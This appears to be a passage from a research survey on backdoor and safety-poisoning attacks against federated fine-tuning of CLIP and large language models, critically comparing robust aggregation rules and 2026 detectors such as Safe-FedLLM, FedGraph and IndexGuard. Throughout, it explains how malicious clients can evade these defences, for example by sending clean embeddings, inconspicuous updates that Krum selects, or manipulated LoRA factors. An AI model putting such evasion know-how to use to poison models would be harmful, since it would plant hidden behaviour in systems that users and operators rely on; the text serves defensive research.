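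The defence failed more seriously when the clients' data were heterogeneous. When the data were fairly similar, it cut the ASR on Aircraft from 86.7% to 0.1%, but in the most uneven division, the ASR was higher with the defence (89.6%) than without it (81.3%). On Food-101, the defence reduced the ASR only from 56.7% to 37.3%. Khan and colleagues nevertheless present these results as further evidence of robustness. The defence may fail because the detector mistakes unusual clean pictures for poisoned ones, so that the m clients the server excludes include honest clients with such pictures instead of malicious ones.

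The defence also depends on malicious clients reporting truthfully. The detector never examines the prompt, and clients do not have to prove that they trained it on the pictures whose embeddings they sent. An attacker who controls the client's software could train on poisoned pictures and submit embeddings of clean ones. SABRE-FL's threat model gives the attacker control of the device, but none of the experiments tests this deception. The defence is therefore more convincing against an outsider who adds poisoned pictures to an honest client's dataset.

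### What the embeddings reveal

The server receives no pictures or labels, but it receives a 512-number embedding of each picture that a client reports on. Khan and colleagues argue that this poses little risk because CLIP was trained to match images with text, not to preserve the details needed to reconstruct an image, but they did not measure how much an embedding reveals.

Even without reconstructing a private picture, the server could estimate what it shows, and often the label that the client withheld. The server has CLIP's text encoder and can compare each picture's embedding with any description, which is how CLIP classifies pictures. This may not matter for photographs of food, but a hospital would have to ask whether its privacy rules allow it to send such embeddings at all. Secure aggregation could not hide the embeddings from the server, because the detector needs each client's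 embeddings separately.

### Malicious prompts that resemble honest ones

A later attack, *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026), relies more on the trigger and less on the poisoned prompt, which can therefore stay closer to the honest clients' prompts. Before the federation begins, the attacker uses the frozen image encoder to prepare the trigger, a small patch in the corner of the picture. The client uploads only its prompt, so the server never receives the trigger.

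One of the 20 clients was malicious, and all 20 took part in each of 20 rounds. Every client held pictures from five classes that no other client had. The experiments covered Caltech-101, Oxford Flowers and UCF101, and tested nine aggregation rules with trained vectors on the text side, the image side or both. Averaged over datasets and types of prompt, the ASR was between 96.6% and 98.3% under every rule. The strongest earlier attack reached 60.9% under plain averaging and 13.2% under FLAME. A fixed patch almost never worked. Its average ASR was 0.27% on Caltech-101 with text prompts, which is consistent with the negative result in *FedPrompt*.

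The increase in ASR from 19.81% to 90.36% reported in the abstract is for Caltech-101 with text prompts, and 19.81% is the ASR of A3FL, not of a federation without an attack. The claim that the attack maintains accuracy is also based on comparisons with other attacks. On Oxford Flowers with text prompts, average accuracy was 60.9%, almost six points lower than with A3FL. Zhang and colleagues report 71.3% for untuned CLIP on this dataset. Training by honest clients apparently achieved little in this federation, which may have made the attack easier. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they report no error bars or repeated runs.

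The only direct evidence that malicious prompts resemble honest ones is a plot that reduces each client's prompt to two dimensions. The malicious prompt lies near the centre of the honest ones, while prompts from earlier attacks lie apart from them. The plot can't show differences in the dimensions it leaves out, and the paper gives no distances. The high ASR under Krum and FLAME indirectly supports the claim, but only if the attack succeeded because of the poisoned prompt.

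The attack by Zhai and colleagues may not depend mainly on poisoning the prompt. On Caltech-101, the prepared trigger had an average attack success rate of 49.75% even when nobody poisoned the prompt. The rate rose to 90.36% in the full attack, where the attacker both trained a malicious prompt and kept adapting the trigger to the current global prompt. Zhai and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts the trigger but sends only honest updates. If such an attacker did nearly as well, the weakness would lie mainly in CLIP itself, and anyone who obtained the final prompt could exploit it without joining the federation.

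### Consequences for defences

A server that checks only updates can remove at most the part of an attack that passes through them. Even if the server had excluded the malicious client in every round, the prepared trigger might still have misled the model on about half of the Caltech-101 pictures. Update checks remain useful against weaker triggers. In SABRE-FL, FLAME stopped most of the attack. The trigger alone seems to have done little there, since the ASR was only 1% to 8% once the server filtered out suspicious clients.

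Embeddings are a more promising place to look for this attack because its trigger has to move them a long way. Zhai and colleagues cite the SABRE-FL detector but don't test it, and none of their nine aggregation rules examines image embeddings. The detector might not detect this attack, because it was trained on faint noise rather than patches. It also performed worst when clients' data were extremely uneven, as they were here. A malicious client could still send embeddings of clean pictures to avoid detection.

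An operator could instead run such a detector on the pictures that users submit to the finished model. This would require no embeddings from clients, and an attacker could not withhold the trigger, because the attack works only if the submitted picture contains it. But a detector that is wrong about one picture in ten could reject too many ordinary pictures for most services. Zhang and colleagues tried STRIP, a different check that overlays each incoming picture with others and flags it if the prediction stays unusually stable. STRIP could not reliably distinguish pictures with their trigger from clean ones.

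## Robust aggregation rules and where their assumptions fail

Most published defences use only the clients' updates. Robust aggregation replaces FedAvg's plain average with a rule meant to limit how far a few unusual updates can move the global model. The best-known rules are older than federated fine-tuning of large language models, and each relies on assumptions about what honest updates look like and what attackers send.

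### Rules that limit lengths and values

Norm clipping shortens every update that is longer than a threshold τ, without changing its direction:

Δᵢ ← Δᵢ · min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ‖).

It assumes that an attacker needs longer updates than honest clients do, so it slows a patient attacker without stopping one.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean instead drops the β largest and β smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The median is guaranteed to lie between the smallest and largest honest values if malicious clients are a minority, and the trimmed mean is if there are at most β of them. This limit becomes weaker as the honest values spread further apart.

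### Rules that select clients

Krum picks the update that lies closest to its neighbours. The operator estimates that f of the n updates are malicious. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours,

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²,

and applies only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead.

The original proof, from 2017, has two conditions. The server needs n ≥ 2f + 3 updates, and the typical distance of an honest update from the honest mean must be less than 1/η of that mean's length, where

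η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)).

With ten updates and three attackers, η is about 9, so honest updates may deviate from the true gradient by at most 11% of its norm. Two such updates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which clients with different data are unlikely to reach. Even if they did, the proof shows only that the update Krum selects points in roughly the right direction on average.

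FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, finds the highest cosine similarity between this sum and any other client's, and reduces the client's weight as that similarity approaches 1. This assumes that there are several attackers with a common goal and that honest clients have diverse data. A lone attacker keeps its weight because its updates don't resemble any other client's. Four identical malicious updates would score very well under Krum but get almost no weight under FoolsGold.

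DnC, short for divide and conquer, looks for the direction v in which the updates vary most. It takes a random subset of the parameters, subtracts the mean update Δ̄ and scores each client by

s(i) = ((Δᵢ − Δ̄)ᵀv)².

In DnC, the server removes the clients with the highest scores, repeats this with other subsets, and averages the updates from the clients that remain every time. DnC assumes that the attackers cause the largest variation, and the operator has to estimate how many attackers there are.

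FLAME combines three measures:

1. The server groups the updates by direction and keeps a group only if it contains more than half of the clients.
2. It shortens the longer updates to the median length.
3. It averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that length.

The first step assumes that most clients are honest and send updates in similar directions, and that malicious updates point in other directions. The noise is meant to remove whatever part of a backdoor gets past the first two steps.

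### Five updates, one of them malicious

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and four honest clients send the updates (2, 8), (4, 2), (6, 6) and (10, 4). Their mean is (5.5, 5). A fifth client wants to make the second parameter as low as possible. It can send an obvious outlier, (6, −60), or an update that lies among the honest ones, (6, 3).

| Rule | With (6, −60) | With (6, 3) |
|---|---|---|
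| Plain average | (5.6, −8.0) | (5.6, 4.6) |
| Clipping at length 11 | (4.6, 1.8) | (5.6, 4.6) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (6.0, 4.0) | (6.0, 4.0) |
| Trimmed mean, β = 1 | (5.3, 4.0) | (5.3, 4.3) |
| DnC, removing one client | (5.5, 5.0) | (6.5, 3.8) |
| Krum, f = 1 | (6.0, 6.0) | (6.0, 3.0) |

In this example, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then applies the update with the lowest score. In the first case, (6, 6) has a score of 20 + 20 = 40, the other honest updates have 60, and the outlier has 7,960. In the second case, the malicious update is close to (4, 2) and (6, 6), so its score is 5 + 9 = 14, while the best honest score is 25. Krum therefore applies the malicious update and discards all four honest ones.

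Every rule in the table handles the outlier better than the plain average does, but none handles the inconspicuous update better, and most handle it worse. DnC removes the honest update (2, 8) because it lies furthest along the main direction of variation. The example has enough updates to meet Krum's first condition but fails the second, because the honest updates typically deviate from their mean by half the mean's length. With five updates and one attacker, Krum's proof allows a deviation of only 24% of that length.

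### Results under safety attacks

Ye and colleagues tested six such rules against their safety attack on Llama2-7B, and *Safe-FedLLM* tested seven on two newer models. Three of the ten clients were malicious. The table gives the MD-Judge score, the percentage of safe answers, when honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat and malicious clients trained on BeaverTails. It also includes the rules Residual, which fits a line through the clients' values for each parameter and gives less weight to values far from it, and LASA, which sparsifies the updates and filters them layer by layer.

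| Rule | Llama2-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 66.15 | 75.77 | 96.15 |
| Plain average | 25.96 | 14.81 | 44.23 |
| Median | 23.85 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 11.35 | 43.46 |
| Krum (Llama2) or Multi-Krum | 27.88 | 20.58 | 59.04 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 16.92 | 67.12 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 18.08 | 60.96 |
| Residual | 23.65 | 12.12 | 45.00 |
| FLAME | – | 18.46 | 61.15 |
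| LASA | – | 16.73 | 49.81 |

On Llama2-7B, Krum, the best of the six rules, raised the score by only 1.92 points after an attack had lowered it by 40. This gain may be chance, because Krum also scored 1.92 points above the plain average in a federation with no malicious clients and WildChat as the honest data.

The abstract's claim that existing defences improve safety by at most 4% slightly understates their effect. With LMSYS-Chat and machine-written harmful data (MaliciousGen), Krum raised the safety score by 5.38 points. With WildChat and the same harmful data, DnC raised it by 15 points on the cruder measure, which searches for refusal phrases. None of these gains came close to undoing the attack. The repair that Ye and colleagues apply after training made the choice of rule almost irrelevant. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the repaired model scored 84.23 after plain averaging and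 between 82.31 and 88.08 after the six rules.

The results on Llama3.1-8B were similar. Multi-Krum, the best rule in the table, recovered about six of the 61 points lost. With WildChat and BeaverTails, all seven rules scored below plain averaging.

Qwen2.5-7B is an important exception. DnC recovered 23 of the 52 points lost, and with MaliciousGen instead of BeaverTails, FLAME raised the score from 31.35 to 69.23, compared with 96.73 without an attack. *Safe-FedLLM* reports these figures in an appendix, but its conclusion still describes traditional statistical defences as failing under parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Some of the gains came with lower helpfulness, which fell on the data in the table from 5.15 out of 10 to 4.58 with DnC and 4.45 with FLAME, but stayed at 5.16 with Multi-Krum.

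The rules may have filtered about equally well on both models. Multi-Krum on Llama3.1-8B and DnC on Qwen2.5-7B each improved safety about as much as removing one of the three malicious clients would have. Removing one client helps Qwen2.5-7B much more, because its safety declined more gradually as the malicious share rose.

### Results under backdoor attacks

In *FedGraph*, Chen and colleagues tested FLAME and FreqFed with an honest majority in every round (six honest clients and four malicious ones). When the attackers tried to make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat insult the user, the mean attack success rate over five triggers was 68% with plain averaging, 74% with FLAME and 72% with FreqFed. It was 63% with RFA, which reduces the influence of updates far from the rest.

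FLAME and FreqFed removed honest clients at a higher rate than malicious ones. FLAME excluded 19% of the malicious updates and 49.5% of the honest ones. The paper gives the first figure as 15.94%, which is not the average of its five results. With four malicious and six honest clients, FLAME kept an average of 3.2 malicious and 3.0 honest ones, which raised the malicious share of the updates from 40% to 52%. FreqFed raised it to 51%.

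Chen and colleagues observed that malicious updates resembled one another more than honest updates did, because the attackers shared a goal. This could explain FLAME's errors. With ten clients, FLAME needs a group of at least six. If the four malicious updates lie close together, the densest group of six consists of those four and two honest updates, and FLAME discards the other four honest ones. Its results for the simplest trigger were close to this pattern, as it caught 7.5% of the malicious updates and discarded 61% of the honest ones.

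The same rule works well on image classifiers. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) ran FLAME on four image datasets with 20 clients, four of them malicious. It caught at least 99.8% of the malicious updates and kept the attack success rate at about 2% or less. It also discarded about 32% of the honest updates, as expected if it usually kept 11 honest clients, the smallest possible majority, and dropped the other five. Compared with plain averaging, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 6.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 13 on CIFAR-100. The paper's text gives losses of 4.35 and 9.93 points, but those figures compare FLAME with the paper's own defence.

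LoRA alone does not explain the difference between the two studies, since FreqFed worked in the LoRA federation of Zhao and colleagues when only a minority of clients had poisoned data. The models in *FedGraph* also still showed signs of having broken down under both rules, with perplexity above 100,000 for FLAME and above 450,000 for FreqFed, so the figures are weak evidence about a federation that trains properly.

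Adding noise without filtering did not help either. The amount that FLAME would add left the mean attack success rate at 65%. A standard, much larger amount reduced it to zero, but only because the model then produced meaningless strings of characters instead of insults.

### Why the rules fail

Some of these tests do not meet the conditions for the rules' guarantees. In both studies of safety attacks, the server sampled only three of the ten clients in each round. Krum needs at least five updates to tolerate one attacker. With n = 3 and f = 1, its score uses no neighbours, so every update gets the same score. The median can tolerate one malicious update out of three, but malicious clients were in the majority in about 18% of rounds.

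With three updates, the trimmed mean is not a distinct rule either. It equals the median if the server drops one value at each end and the plain average if it drops none. In all four combinations of data that Ye and colleagues tested, the trimmed mean scored closer to the plain average than to the median. Its score differed from the plain average's by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If the server dropped nothing, those differences are due to chance, and Krum's difference of 1.92 points, which is hardly larger, may be too.

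Ye and colleagues also tested Krum and DnC in federations of 50 and 100 clients. With 50 clients, the plain average scored 11.35, Krum 10.77 and DnC 12.88. With 100, the scores were 9.42, 14.04 and 15.19. If 30% of the sampled clients are malicious, Krum needs at least eight updates, so these runs test it fairly only if the server sampled at least eight clients. Ye and colleagues do not state how many it sampled, and the number may have been three, as in the main experiments. In the ten-client federation, including every client would have met Krum's requirement, since three attackers require nine updates.

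The second problem is that honest updates differ because the clients' data differ, and adding clients would not remove it. The median can then fall within a wide range of honest values, Krum's condition on the spread of honest updates fails, and rules that remove outliers remove honest clients with unusual data. How much this matters depends on the dataset. In the image experiments of Abacha and colleagues, FoolsGold held the mean attack success rate to 2.6% on handwritten digits but left it at 97.5% on pictures of clothing.

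Heterogeneous data do not necessarily help the attack itself. Under plain averaging, Chen and colleagues measured a mean attack success rate of 56% with the most uneven division of the data and 73% with a nearly even one, which contradicts their statement that heterogeneity amplifies backdoors. They varied only how text lengths were distributed among clients, a mild form of heterogeneity compared with different languages or medical specialties. They did not test how heterogeneity affects FLAME and FreqFed.

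A third difficulty would remain even with many clients and similar data. In a safety attack, a harmful update can closely resemble an honest one. Like (6, 3) in the example, it is then not an outlier, so a rule that looks for outliers will not detect it. Ye and colleagues examined the weights that Krum assigned in a federation with five kinds of data and found that it had excluded two honest clients.

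If the server applies a rule to LoRA's factors B and A instead of their product, the rule's guarantee may not hold for the product. Suppose B and A are single numbers, two honest clients send (1, 3) and (3, 1), and a malicious one sends (3, 3). The median of each factor is 3, a value that an honest client also sent, so the median's guarantee holds for both factors. But the product is 9, three times the change that either honest client proposed. None of the studies above tested this kind of attack on the median.

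### The conflict with secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates. The median requires the individual values, Krum requires the distances between updates, DnC requires their variation, and FoolsGold and FLAME require their directions. An operator who wants to use these rules in the ordinary way must therefore give up secure aggregation.

Clipping is the rule most nearly compatible with secure aggregation, because each client can shorten its own update before masking it. But a malicious client can skip this step, so the server needs a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is short enough. In principle, several servers can also work together to compute a median or Krum scores on encrypted data, but this takes far more computation than a sum.

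Another compromise is to divide the clients into small groups, use secure aggregation within each group and apply a robust rule to the group sums. One malicious client then contaminates its group's whole sum. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server pairs clients at random, the probability that the three land in different pairs is 8/9 × 6/8 = 2/3. In that case, three of the five sums are contaminated, a majority, although 70% of the clients are honest. Grouping is safer in larger federations with a smaller share of malicious clients.

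Rules that rely on a client's history, such as FoolsGold, also require the server to recognise the same client from one round to the next, so clients cannot be fully anonymous even if their names stay hidden.

### Recent defences from image classification

Newer defences try to reduce the number of honest clients that a filter rejects. FedSurrogate, the method of Abacha and colleagues, begins with the observation that a backdoor often affects only a few layers of a network. It works in three stages:

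1. For each layer, the server calculates how much the clients' updates disagree in direction. It selects the five layers with the most disagreement and groups the clients by those layers alone.
2. A second test, which also uses scores from earlier rounds, moves some clients from the trusted group to the suspects and others back.
3. For each client that remains a suspect, the server replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client and includes the result in the average at a reduced weight.

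The paper is unclear about the second stage. It describes the score as high for honest clients and low for attackers, but the algorithm removes trusted clients with unusually high scores and readmits suspects with low ones.

FedSurrogate kept the attack success rate at 2.1% or less on all four datasets, against attacks that included split triggers and Neurotoxin. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 9% of honest clients, and its average accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of plain averaging.

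All these experiments trained small image classifiers in full, without adapters. Anyone applying these defences to LoRA would have to choose whether to measure disagreement in B, in A or in their product. Results do not carry over reliably even between image datasets. Against AlignIns, a defence that compares the directions and signs of updates, the mean attack success rate was 0.18% on CIFAR-100 and 95% on the clothing pictures.

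*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) addresses adaptive attackers more directly. Its defence, FedMAST, combines many measurements, on the theory that an attacker who suppresses one sign of a backdoor makes another more visible. One pair, for example, checks for updates that stay close to earlier ones overall but have an unusually large change in a late layer. The server flags a client if at least two of three main tests find it suspicious, or if the structure of its updates drifts steadily over many rounds. It also compares each round's accepted updates, as a group, with a record of earlier accepted ones. If the whole round looks suspicious, the server can use a median or trimmed mean instead of the average, or leave the model unchanged.

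Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST against an attack they designed to hide the signs that FedMAST measures. Over 200 rounds, the attack success rate was 1.53% with FedMAST, 32.84% with FLAME, 99.67% with Multi-Krum and 100% with plain averaging. This is a stronger test than attacks designed without the defence in mind. But the same people built the attack and the defence, and the attacker did not know the server's thresholds, its records of earlier rounds or the current honest updates. An attacker who takes part from the start might also influence the record of accepted updates if the server builds it during training.

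FedMAST would need changes to work on a LoRA adapter because many of its measurements refer to the numbered stages and final classification layer of an image network. An adapter for a language model has neither, so developers would have to choose new measurements and find out again which ones an attacker cannot suppress together.

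## Detecting malicious clients from their adapter updates

In 2026, researchers published four detectors for federated language models. Safe-FedLLM applies a trained classifier to part of each client's adapter, FedGraph compares whole adapters with one another, IndexGuard compares only which parameters changed most, and FedLNS examines the normalisation layers. In the papers that introduced them, the first three recognise malicious clients far more reliably than the classical rules. These results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that malicious updates do not form a cluster.

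### Safe-FedLLM: a classifier trained on known attacks

In *Safe-FedLLM*, the server prepares before the federation begins. It simulates a federation in which half the clients are malicious and records how the B matrices in the model's first layer change during local training. Let x be these changes, written as one long vector and divided by its length. The server then fits a logistic regression,

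s = σ(aᵀx + c),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a and c come from the labelled examples. The score s estimates the probability that a client is malicious, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as a detection. The classifier stays fixed during the real federation.

For Llama3.1-8B at rank 8, the total of 3.41 million trained parameters suggests that the adapters sit on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. In that case, x has 40,960 entries, so the classifier uses about 1.2% of the adapter's parameters.

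The server multiplies each client's usual aggregation weight by a security factor between 0 and 1. The paper compares three ways to calculate it:

- Client-Level scores the finished update and averages the resulting factor over all rounds in which the client has taken part.
- Step-Level scores the adapter after each of the client's ten training steps. The factor is the share of steps that looked harmless, with older rounds counting for less.
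- Shadow-Level has each client train a second adapter, which serves only for inspection and never enters the global model. If a share ρ of its steps look malicious, the factor is (1 − ρ)⁷, so three suspicious steps out of ten reduce it to 0.08.

If the average factor in a round falls below 0.2, the server leaves the model unchanged. This protects the model when the server happens to sample only malicious clients.

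The table gives the MD-Judge safety score with three malicious clients out of ten.

| Model, honest and malicious data | No attack | Plain average | Client-Level | Step-Level | Shadow-Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | 75.77 | 14.81 | 65.96 | 76.35 | 77.12 |
| Llama3.1-8B, WildChat and MaliciousGen | 52.69 | 5.77 | 55.77 | 52.50 | 51.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | 96.15 | 44.23 | 56.73 | 58.46 | 96.92 |
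| Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat and MaliciousGen | 95.77 | 26.35 | 95.77 | 95.38 | 96.35 |

Shadow-Level restored safety to roughly the level seen without an attack in every case. The other two variants worked well on Llama3.1-8B but recovered less than a third of the lost safety on Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, where Multi-Krum and FoolsGold did better.

The paper gives error rates only for Llama3.1-8B. Client-Level caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 17% of honest ones. Shadow-Level caught at least 99% of malicious steps and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. These percentages are consistent with 60 client submissions, the number that 20 rounds with three clients each would produce. With a malicious share of 30%, attackers sent only 20 of those submissions, all from the same three clients.

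Near-perfect detection did not always preserve safety. When half the clients were malicious and the honest ones held WildChat data, the safety score under Shadow-Level fell to 41.54 with BeaverTails and 36.73 with MaliciousGen. The detector missed almost nothing, so the score probably fell because only five clients were left to supply refusals.

Training took 2 hours 40 minutes with any variant, five minutes longer than without a defence. However, Shadow-Level doubled the graphics memory needed from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, more than most consumer cards have, although the paper describes the method as lightweight.

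The classifier also works only for the model it was trained on, and only if the clients start from the same random adapter. The second restriction exists because LoRA's gradient for B is the gradient for the full matrix multiplied by Aᵀ, so a different A changes the meaning of every entry in x. Clients also train A during the federation, which may be one reason the precision of Client-Level and Step-Level declined over the rounds. Both variants therefore stop updating their factors after round 20, so a client that behaves well until then and poisons its data afterwards would keep its good rating.

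### FedGraph: grouping clients by their neighbours

FedGraph needs no labelled attacks. Its premise is that malicious clients share a goal and therefore send similar updates, while honest clients differ. In each round, the server follows three steps:

1. It calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of LoRA updates and connects two clients if the value exceeds 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many neighbours it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others (betweenness), and how close it is to the rest of the graph (closeness).
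3. It groups the clients by these numbers with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that can leave points unassigned. A group must contain more than half the clients, and clients outside it get a weight of zero.

FLAME also uses HDBSCAN and requires a majority group, yet it removed mostly honest clients in the same experiments. An example from Chen and colleagues suggests why FedGraph's second step helps. In one round, each of the four malicious clients was connected to the other three, while the six honest clients had no connections. If the updates were grouped directly, the four malicious clients would form the core of any cluster. In FedGraph, the six honest clients all have the description (0, 0, 0) because none of them resembles any other client, and this shared description makes them the majority group.

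In another example, the six honest clients were all connected to one another, which contradicts the premise that honest updates are dispersed. FedGraph could still separate the groups because honest clients had five neighbours and malicious ones had three. Betweenness was zero for every client in both examples, although it was the most useful of the three numbers on average. Leaving it out lowered the detection rate from 95.5% to 84.5%.

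That 95.5% is the average over five triggers for attackers who tried to make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat insult its users. FedGraph wrongly removed 2.33% of honest updates and reduced the ASR, here the share of triggered prompts that produced an insult, to zero. The abstract's claim that the ASR is consistently below 10% is too strong. With one trigger, LLaMA complied with 21% of harmful requests that contained it and none that didn't, so the backdoor still worked. Two refusal backdoors also kept ASRs of 15% and 18%.

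The filtered model had a perplexity of 353, compared with more than 100,000 under the other rules. It was much better than the unfiltered model but probably still not good, so something besides the attack may have gone wrong in the federation where these detection rates were measured.

Detection was harder when the data was divided unevenly. In the most uneven division, the average detection rate was 85% and the false-alarm rate 5%, but for a trigger that mentions the year 2024, the detection rate was 56% and the false-alarm rate 15%.

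In a test with 50 clients that each trained for only two steps, comparing every pair of clients added about 0.6 seconds to a round, or about 20%. The comparison takes the same time however long the clients train, so it would add less than 3% with the 15 steps used in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues instead expect the percentage to stay similar with longer local training.

### IndexGuard: comparing positions instead of values

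FedGraph and Safe-FedLLM both require access to individual clients' adapter changes. Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, propose a detector that is compatible with secure aggregation. After local training, each client ranks the parameters of its query and value adapters by how much they changed and sends the server the positions of the K largest changes, without their values. The server measures the overlap between the position sets Sᵢ and Sⱼ of two clients:

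IOSᵢⱼ = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / K.

It then divides the clients into two clusters by this measure. It treats the smaller cluster as suspicious if that cluster has at most 0.7 times as many members as the larger one and its cohesion (average internal overlap) exceeds the median cohesion of the clusters by at least 0.05. Clients in a suspicious cluster are excluded from the secure aggregation that follows.

In the main tests, 6 of 30 clients were malicious and poisoned 5% of their data. Detection accuracy was between 98.2% and 100% on two text-classification datasets and two instruction datasets, compared with 80% for a detector that flagged nobody. In a separate run with ten clients, the attack success rate approached 100% without the defence and stayed low with it. Ordinary accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.5% on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% on news, which Dogani and colleagues attribute to the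 loss of the excluded clients' data. The check lengthened a round by about 0.1% with a three-billion-parameter model.

The published decision rule would have accepted all nine malicious clients in the published example, which shows the overlap between 30 clients. The average overlap works out at 0.33 among malicious clients, 0.29 among honest ones and about 0.24 between the groups. With two clusters, the median cohesion is halfway between 0.33 and 0.29, which is 0.31. Adding the margin of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.36, above the malicious group's 0.33. Either the example is unusual or the experiments used a different rule.

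Sending positions also reveals something about a client's data. Dogani and colleagues therefore suggest that clients scramble the positions with a shared secret key, which leaves the overlaps unchanged. A server could obtain the key by colluding with a single client.

### FedLNS: normalisation layers

Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a model and contain only a tiny part of its parameters. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the changes in these parameters as a client's signature. The server stores the latest signature of every client it has seen. For each parameter, it calculates the median and the typical distance from the median. It uses these to measure how far each current client deviates, then tests statistically whether the deviations fit one group or two. If two groups fit better, it averages only the updates from the group that deviates less.

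The method doesn't need labelled attacks or an estimate of how many clients are malicious. When 40% of 200 clients were malicious, it achieved lower perplexity than six other defences on three types of language model, with reductions of up to 18.57%.

These models were trained in full from scratch, and the attack replaced the correct next words with wrong ones to make the model worse overall. The result is only indirect evidence about adapters. Ordinary LoRA freezes the normalisation layers, so every client's signature would be exactly zero. FedLNS could be applied directly to a federation that trains the normalisation factors, a method that Li, Ngai and colleagues found vulnerable to safety attacks, but it is unknown whether FedLNS would detect a safety attack or a backdoor.

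### Are malicious updates distinguishable?

Ye and colleagues compared whole updates, while *Safe-FedLLM* uses a trained classifier against the same kind of attack. Their findings can both be right, because a classifier can use a difference between updates that hardly affects their overall similarity.

As a simplified example, suppose each update is

x = √0.50 · g + √0.48 · n + √0.02 · y · v.

Here g is the component all clients share, n is a random vector that differs between clients, and v is a direction that distinguishes malicious clients (y = 1) from honest ones (y = −1). All three have length 1. Updates from two clients of the same kind then have a cosine similarity of about 0.52, and updates from two clients of different kinds about 0.48. Ordinary differences between datasets could easily hide this gap of 0.04. If v is known, however, a classifier can project each update onto it, which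 gives about 0.14 for a malicious client and −0.14 for an honest one. If the random part is spread evenly over 40,960 dimensions, it typically shifts these values by only 0.003.

Even if such a direction exists, it may not represent harmfulness. All the malicious examples used to train the classifier seem to have come from BeaverTails or MaliciousGen, and all the honest ones from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The test federation used different samples from the same four datasets. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the length, format or style of BeaverTails answers. It might then flag an honest hospital with unusual text and accept an attacker who writes harmful answers in the style of LMSYS-Chat.

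The plots in *Safe-FedLLM* cannot settle this, because they use linear discriminant analysis, which finds the projection of the data that best separates the labelled groups. Good separation on training examples is also weak evidence here. If the simulation sampled clients as the main experiments did, its ten rounds yielded 300 labelled steps for each combination of datasets, and a linear classifier with 40,960 inputs can separate almost any 300 examples, even with random labels. The detection rates in new runs are better evidence because they rule out memorisation, but the classifier could still be recognising the datasets.

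*Safe-FedLLM* reports no test on unseen datasets or a different kind of attack. A simple test would train the classifier with BeaverTails as the only malicious data and evaluate it on MaliciousGen. A stricter test would give honest clients the safe answers from BeaverTails. If the classifier flagged those clients too, it would have learned to recognise the dataset.

Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. Ye and colleagues examined updates from the last of 100 rounds, while Safe-FedLLM's error rates appear to cover only the first 20. The falling precision of two Safe-FedLLM variants suggests that late updates are harder to classify. Applying both methods to the same updates would show how much of the disagreement is due to timing, but nobody has done this.

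FedGraph finds groups of malicious clients by the similarity of their whole updates, without labelled examples. This works at least partly because the malicious clients in its attack all taught the model to respond to a trigger with the same insult, which honest clients never did. In a safety attack, by contrast, the harmful answers vary and resemble helpful ones.

FedGraph also sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests, but the honest clients in that experiment trained on refusals to the same kind of request, so their updates directly opposed the malicious ones. In Ye and colleagues' federations, refusals made up only part of the honest clients' conversations. An operator therefore cannot assume that malicious clients who stand out as a group under one attack will also stand out under another.

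### Attackers who act alone, lie or adapt

The detectors depend on different assumptions about the attacker.

| Detector | Needs labelled attacks | Can flag a lone attacker | Relies on extra reports from clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FedLLM, Client-Level | yes | yes | no |
| Safe-FedLLM, Step-Level | yes | yes | yes |
| Safe-FedLLM, Shadow-Level | yes | yes | yes |
| FedGraph | no | in 30% to 40% of cases | no |
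| IndexGuard | no | no | yes |
| FedLNS | no | in principle | no |

FedGraph and IndexGuard look for attackers whose updates resemble one another. IndexGuard's rule cannot flag a lone attacker because cohesion is undefined for a cluster with one member. FedGraph detected a lone attacker in 30% to 40% of cases and wrongly removed 8% to 14% of honest updates in the same runs.

Chen and colleagues answer that a lone attacker achieves little even without a defence, but a lone attacker did plant a backdoor in the news classifier of Li, Wang and colleagues, which trained for longer. Larger groups of attackers can also escape detection. With three malicious clients and the trigger that mentions 2024, FedGraph caught only 17% of malicious updates, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 34%, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

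Dogani and colleagues similarly argue that attackers benefit from cooperating. When three malicious clients among ten used the same trigger, the attack success rate reached nearly 99% by round 9. When each used a different type of trigger, the rate averaged 33% by round 10. A modified version of IndexGuard detected groups with different triggers with 90% to 100% accuracy. However, if this version finds nothing suspicious, it still removes the cluster least similar to the majority, so it would exclude at least one client even if every client were honest.

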